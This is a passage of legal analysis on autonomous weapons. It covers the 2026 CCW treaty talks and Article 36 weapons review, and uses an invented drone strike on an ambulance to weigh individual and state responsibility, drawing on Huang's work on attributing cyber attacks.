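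There is a case for settling the definition first, since a state can hardly judge a ban without knowing which weapons it covers. But CCW decisions require consensus, so any state that does not want a treaty can refuse to agree on the definition. States can also define a weapon while negotiating a treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for instance, contains a detailed test for which munitions it covers, including how many submunitions they hold.

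In October 2026, a group of seven countries proposed negotiating a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the CCW review conference, suggested 2028 instead. Løvold (2026) described both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, published in a newsletter on the laws of war. At the conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, a clear majority at first supported the 2028 plan.

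The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with much less. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" also disappeared in the final hours. That phrase would have committed states to the two-tier approach that the ICRC and China both propose, without settling which weapons to prohibit and which to restrict.

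The United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats cited in Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. They did not name China, but this is only weak evidence that China wanted a treaty on the majority's terms. The expert group now has until 2028 to report back, and its mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding or which weapons it will cover.

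## Legal review before use and responsibility after unlawful harm

States have not yet agreed on a treaty about autonomous weapons. For now, the main legal check on these weapons before they are used is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

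### Who reviews a new weapon

Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 doesn't say which officials should conduct the review, and a state need not disclose the result. The reviewers are usually government or military lawyers, who rely on engineers for the technical evidence. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025), a policy note for a commission set up by the Dutch government, describes the article as a duty of conduct that leaves states some discretion. Some have proposed a stricter, binding review by several states together, but the idea is at an early stage.

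Li Qiang and Xie Dan (2019), in *Legal regulation of AI weapons under international humanitarian law*, set out four questions for the reviewer:

1. Does a specific treaty prohibit the weapon, as treaties do for chemical and biological weapons?
2. Would it cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
3. Is it likely to have indiscriminate effects?
4. Is it consistent with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

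The last question comes from the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself.

For autonomous weapons, the question about indiscriminate effects is the hardest, because the answer depends on where an army uses them, as with the munition near the town. The words "some or all circumstances" let a reviewer address this by limiting approval to certain places or targets.

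Yang identifies two further disputes. The first is whether the review covers only the prototype or also later versions, and whether it extends to the software and its training data. The second is whether a weapon fails the review if its use would break international law other than IHL. The text of Article 36 largely resolves the second dispute, since it refers to any other rule of international law that applies to the state.

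As a party to the protocol, China must carry out these reviews. Li and Xie don't say which Chinese authority does so, or how. This omission isn't evidence that China neglects the duty, because Article 36 permits secrecy. Li and Xie want states to develop national procedures, especially for transparency, and think that countries advanced in AI should set an example. They don't name China, but presumably include it.

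### Why one test is not enough

Robots become less predictable as they become more autonomous, according to the summary of a 2014 expert meeting in the ICRC's *自主武器系统*. In a master's thesis at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, Chen Yi-Lin (2023) argues that operators cannot know the criteria on which a weapon that uses machine learning acts, and doubts that existing review is sufficient.

A reviewer might need thousands of test results. In an invented example, an army is buying a drone that hunts armoured troop carriers, and it wants to be 95 per cent confident that the software mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 for a carrier. The drone would have to complete about 3,000 trials with ambulances without a mistake, because a drone with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

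The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Four kinds of weather, day and night, three kinds of terrain and five models of ambulance make 120 combinations, so running 3,000 trials of each would require 360,000 in total. Engineers can reduce this number with simulations, or by assuming that similar conditions give similar results, but they have to test those assumptions too.

Suppose the manufacturer then retrains the software to find more carriers and, without anyone noticing, the error rate for dusty ambulances rises to one in 50. A review limited to the hardware would miss this. A weapon that keeps learning in the field could change in the same way between two strikes, without a new version to review.

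The obvious remedy is to review the weapon again after significant changes, though not necessarily by repeating all the trials. If the new error rate with dusty ambulances is one in 50, 150 trials with them have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one mistake. This works only if someone thinks to test for dust. A full review of every update could also delay a correction and leave soldiers using a worse version. It would make more sense to require one for changes to target recognition than for a new battery.

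The army could also switch off learning before deployment, so that it uses the same version it reviewed. This is probably the simplest safeguard, though fixed software can still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Liao Kuei-Ying (2022), in *論國際法之新武器法律審查制度*, also points to a lack of effective testing standards. Liao, a military legal officer in Taiwan, recommends that lawyers work with engineers during development and that states borrow the American two-stage review. Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Liao hopes that national review could replace international supervision, which seems optimistic because each state judges its own weapons, often in secret.

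### A strike on an ambulance

Suppose the army skips the new review and sends the updated drone over a road near the front. Dust covers the red crescent on an ambulance. The drone misidentifies the ambulance as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing the driver and two patients. IHL protects ambulances, including the enemy army's, unless the enemy misuses them to cause harm.

A prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind as well as the deaths to convict anyone of a war crime. Yang notes that the usual standard requires a person to know that the harm will follow, even if it isn't the aim. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia has used a looser standard, which covers a person who foresees the harm as a real possibility and accepts it.

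The operator is closest to the strike but may be the hardest person to convict. An operator who launches an approved drone in an approved area has little reason to expect that it will hit an ambulance. The case against the operator is much stronger if live video showed the ambulance and the operator had time to call off the strike but did nothing.

Li and Xie reported in 2019 that many Chinese researchers think end users must bear primary responsibility for wrongful targeting by AI weapons. The researchers base this on Article 35(1) of Additional Protocol I, which says that the parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited right to choose their weapons. This is a weak basis for blaming an operator, because the article is about the parties, not individual soldiers. Holding users responsible prevents soldiers from simply blaming the machine, but it does not establish the state of mind required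 for a criminal conviction.

For fully autonomous weapons, Li and Xie place criminal responsibility on whoever decides to use them, normally senior commanders and civilian officials. The prosecutor would have to prove what the commander knew about the drone. Suppose an engineer had warned him that it mistakes one dusty ambulance in 50 for a carrier. The risk for any one ambulance is 2 per cent, so he could hardly be said to know that the drone would hit it. But if the drones encounter 150 dusty ambulances during a campaign, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 95 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who approved the whole campaign knew such a mistake would happen. It is unclear whether a court would accept this kind of statistical knowledge.

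Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. This rule is of limited help because a drone is not a subordinate and the operator may have committed no crime. Prosecution may be easier under national military law, which often punishes negligence.

A programmer who deliberately made the drone attack ambulances would be an obvious suspect. In this example, the prosecutor would have to show who caused the error and what that person knew about the likely result. Dozens of engineers may have worked on the software, some before the war, and perhaps none can explain why retraining made it worse. Li and Xie write that programmers, like end users, must take all feasible precautions under Article 57. This seems to stretch the article, whose main duties fall on those who plan or decide upon an attack.

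The manufacturer is a company, and the International Criminal Court can try only people. The victims' families might sue the manufacturer in a national court, where they would have to prove that a defect caused the deaths. The evidence may consist of code and flight records that the army keeps secret. In the United States, a military supplier has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about but the government did not. A company that had hidden the dust problem could not rely on this defence.

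If the drone came from abroad, the exporting state may have duties under the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires parties to assess whether weapons they export could be used for serious violations of IHL. Yang adds that it is unsettled whether AI software counts as "parts and components" under the treaty. An update sent over the internet might therefore escape controls that applied to the drone.

### The state's responsibility and Huang's work on attribution

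To hold the state responsible, the victims' government must show that the strike is attributable to that state and broke an international obligation. It does not generally have to find a guilty individual first. Huang's work is most useful on attribution.

Huang published two papers on the attribution of cyber attacks in 2014. The one in the *Baltic Yearbook* is a preliminary assessment of how the existing rules apply. It was part of a symposium on low-intensity cyber operations, according to the contents list in *New Volume* (2015). The other is in Chinese, *论网络攻击在国际法上的归因* (2014) ("On the Attribution of Cyber Attacks in International Law"). Both concern the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001.

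Huang argues in the Chinese article that these rules are still adequate for cyber attacks. Such attacks are unusual because it is hard to identify who carried them out. He thinks states should address that uncertainty through cooperation and better technology rather than by loosening the legal test, which would risk holding innocent states responsible.

Huang has no doubt that an attack by a state organ is attributable to the state, even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed orders. If one state has placed an organ at another's disposal, the second state may be responsible. He illustrates the difference between fact and law with the American indictment of five Chinese soldiers for hacking in May 2014. The two governments disagreed about whether the soldiers had done the hacking, but not about whether a soldier's acts could be attributed to China.

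This part of Huang's argument would help with the ambulance case, although he does not apply it there himself. An army is a state organ, and its soldiers launched the drone, so the state could not avoid attribution by showing that they had sent it outside the approved area or that nobody had ordered a strike on an ambulance. The victims' government might still have to prove whose drone it was, especially if several armies use the same model.

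The rest of the article is about private hackers. Huang defends the International Court of Justice's test of "effective control", under which a state is responsible only if it controlled the particular operation in which the violation occurred. General support for a group, such as money, training and weapons, is not enough. He rejects the looser test of "overall control", which the Yugoslavia tribunal used in its 1999 *Tadić* judgment, partly because the tribunal was deciding whether a war was international, not whether a state was responsible.

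He also objects to proposals to attribute a cyberattack to a state merely because it came from the state's territory or the state failed to prevent it. The 2007 attacks on Estonia involved about 85,000 computers in 178 countries, most of them hijacked. He argues that a state that fails to stop hackers may be responsible for that failure, but that attributing the attack to the state could let the victim use force against it in self-defence.

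Huang says he wants to clarify what position China should take, and he thinks looser rules would help Western governments put pressure on China. But his legal conclusion does not depend on that concern. Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016), also supports effective control and warns that a looser test would make unfounded accusations easier.

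None of this is needed for a drone that soldiers launch. "Effective control" here means a state's control over people outside its own organs, not how closely a person supervises a weapon. It could matter if a state gave autonomous drones to a militia, or if a private contractor launched the drone. A state is responsible even when a soldier on duty exceeds instructions, but Mačák explains that it is not normally responsible when a contractor who acts only on its instructions does so.

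Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* that AI systems can act with little or no direct human intervention and so obscure the human agency on which state responsibility traditionally relies. The group includes Ying, Huang's co-author on distinction, but not Huang himself. Their concern is more serious for an anonymous cyber attack than for this drone, because the decision to launch the drone was already an act of the army.

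Proving a breach is probably the harder part. The state could say that its soldiers made a reasonable mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the rule of distinction. The victims' government could reply that the army failed to take feasible precautions, since a short test would probably have revealed the problem with dust. It could also rely on the missing review. Yang treats the use of an inadequately tested or reviewed autonomous weapon as a separate ground of state responsibility. To get compensation for the deaths, though, the government would still need to connect them to the missing review.

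### Whether there is an accountability gap

The case for an accountability gap is that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. The operator trusted the commander, the commander trusted the engineers, and the engineers did not know about the dust, so no single person knew enough to be guilty. If a soldier had fired at the ambulance himself, a court could at least have asked what he saw and whether he was reckless, but with the drone there may be nobody to ask. Liao also lists diluted responsibility among the obstacles to reviewing these weapons. Commanders might prefer not to learn about a weapon's faults, because knowing about them would make the commanders easier to prosecute.

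State responsibility doesn't fully solve this. Nobody goes to prison under it, and an international court can hear the case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The families usually depend on their own government to bring a claim.

But people already make mistakes in war for which nobody goes to prison. In October 2015 the human crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, saying that none of them had meant to attack a hospital.

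Marta Bo, in a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, denies that wartime mistakes inevitably leave an accountability gap, with or without AI. Existing law gives this view some support. A commander must take feasible precautions whatever the weapon, and can face charges if he knew enough about its faults. The state remains responsible for its armed forces' unlawful acts even if no individual is guilty. Li and Xie similarly insist that people must not use an AI system's "error" as an excuse.

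The responsibility gap therefore seems real but narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because it mostly concerns criminal punishment for deaths that nobody intended or clearly foresaw. States could narrow it further by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, and by requiring armies to keep a record of the software version, test results and images from each strike. These records would help even without a new crime, because they would show who had known about the dust.

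Huang wanted to leave the attribution rules alone because he opposed changing the law to make up for missing facts. That reason does not count much against such a crime, because here a court could know every fact and still have no crime to punish. In *国际法在网络空间的适用* (2016), an article on how international law applies in cyberspace, he favoured new treaties where existing rules are absent or unclear. He was writing about problems such as a cyber arms race and did not discuss weapons review or the criminal responsibility of individuals.
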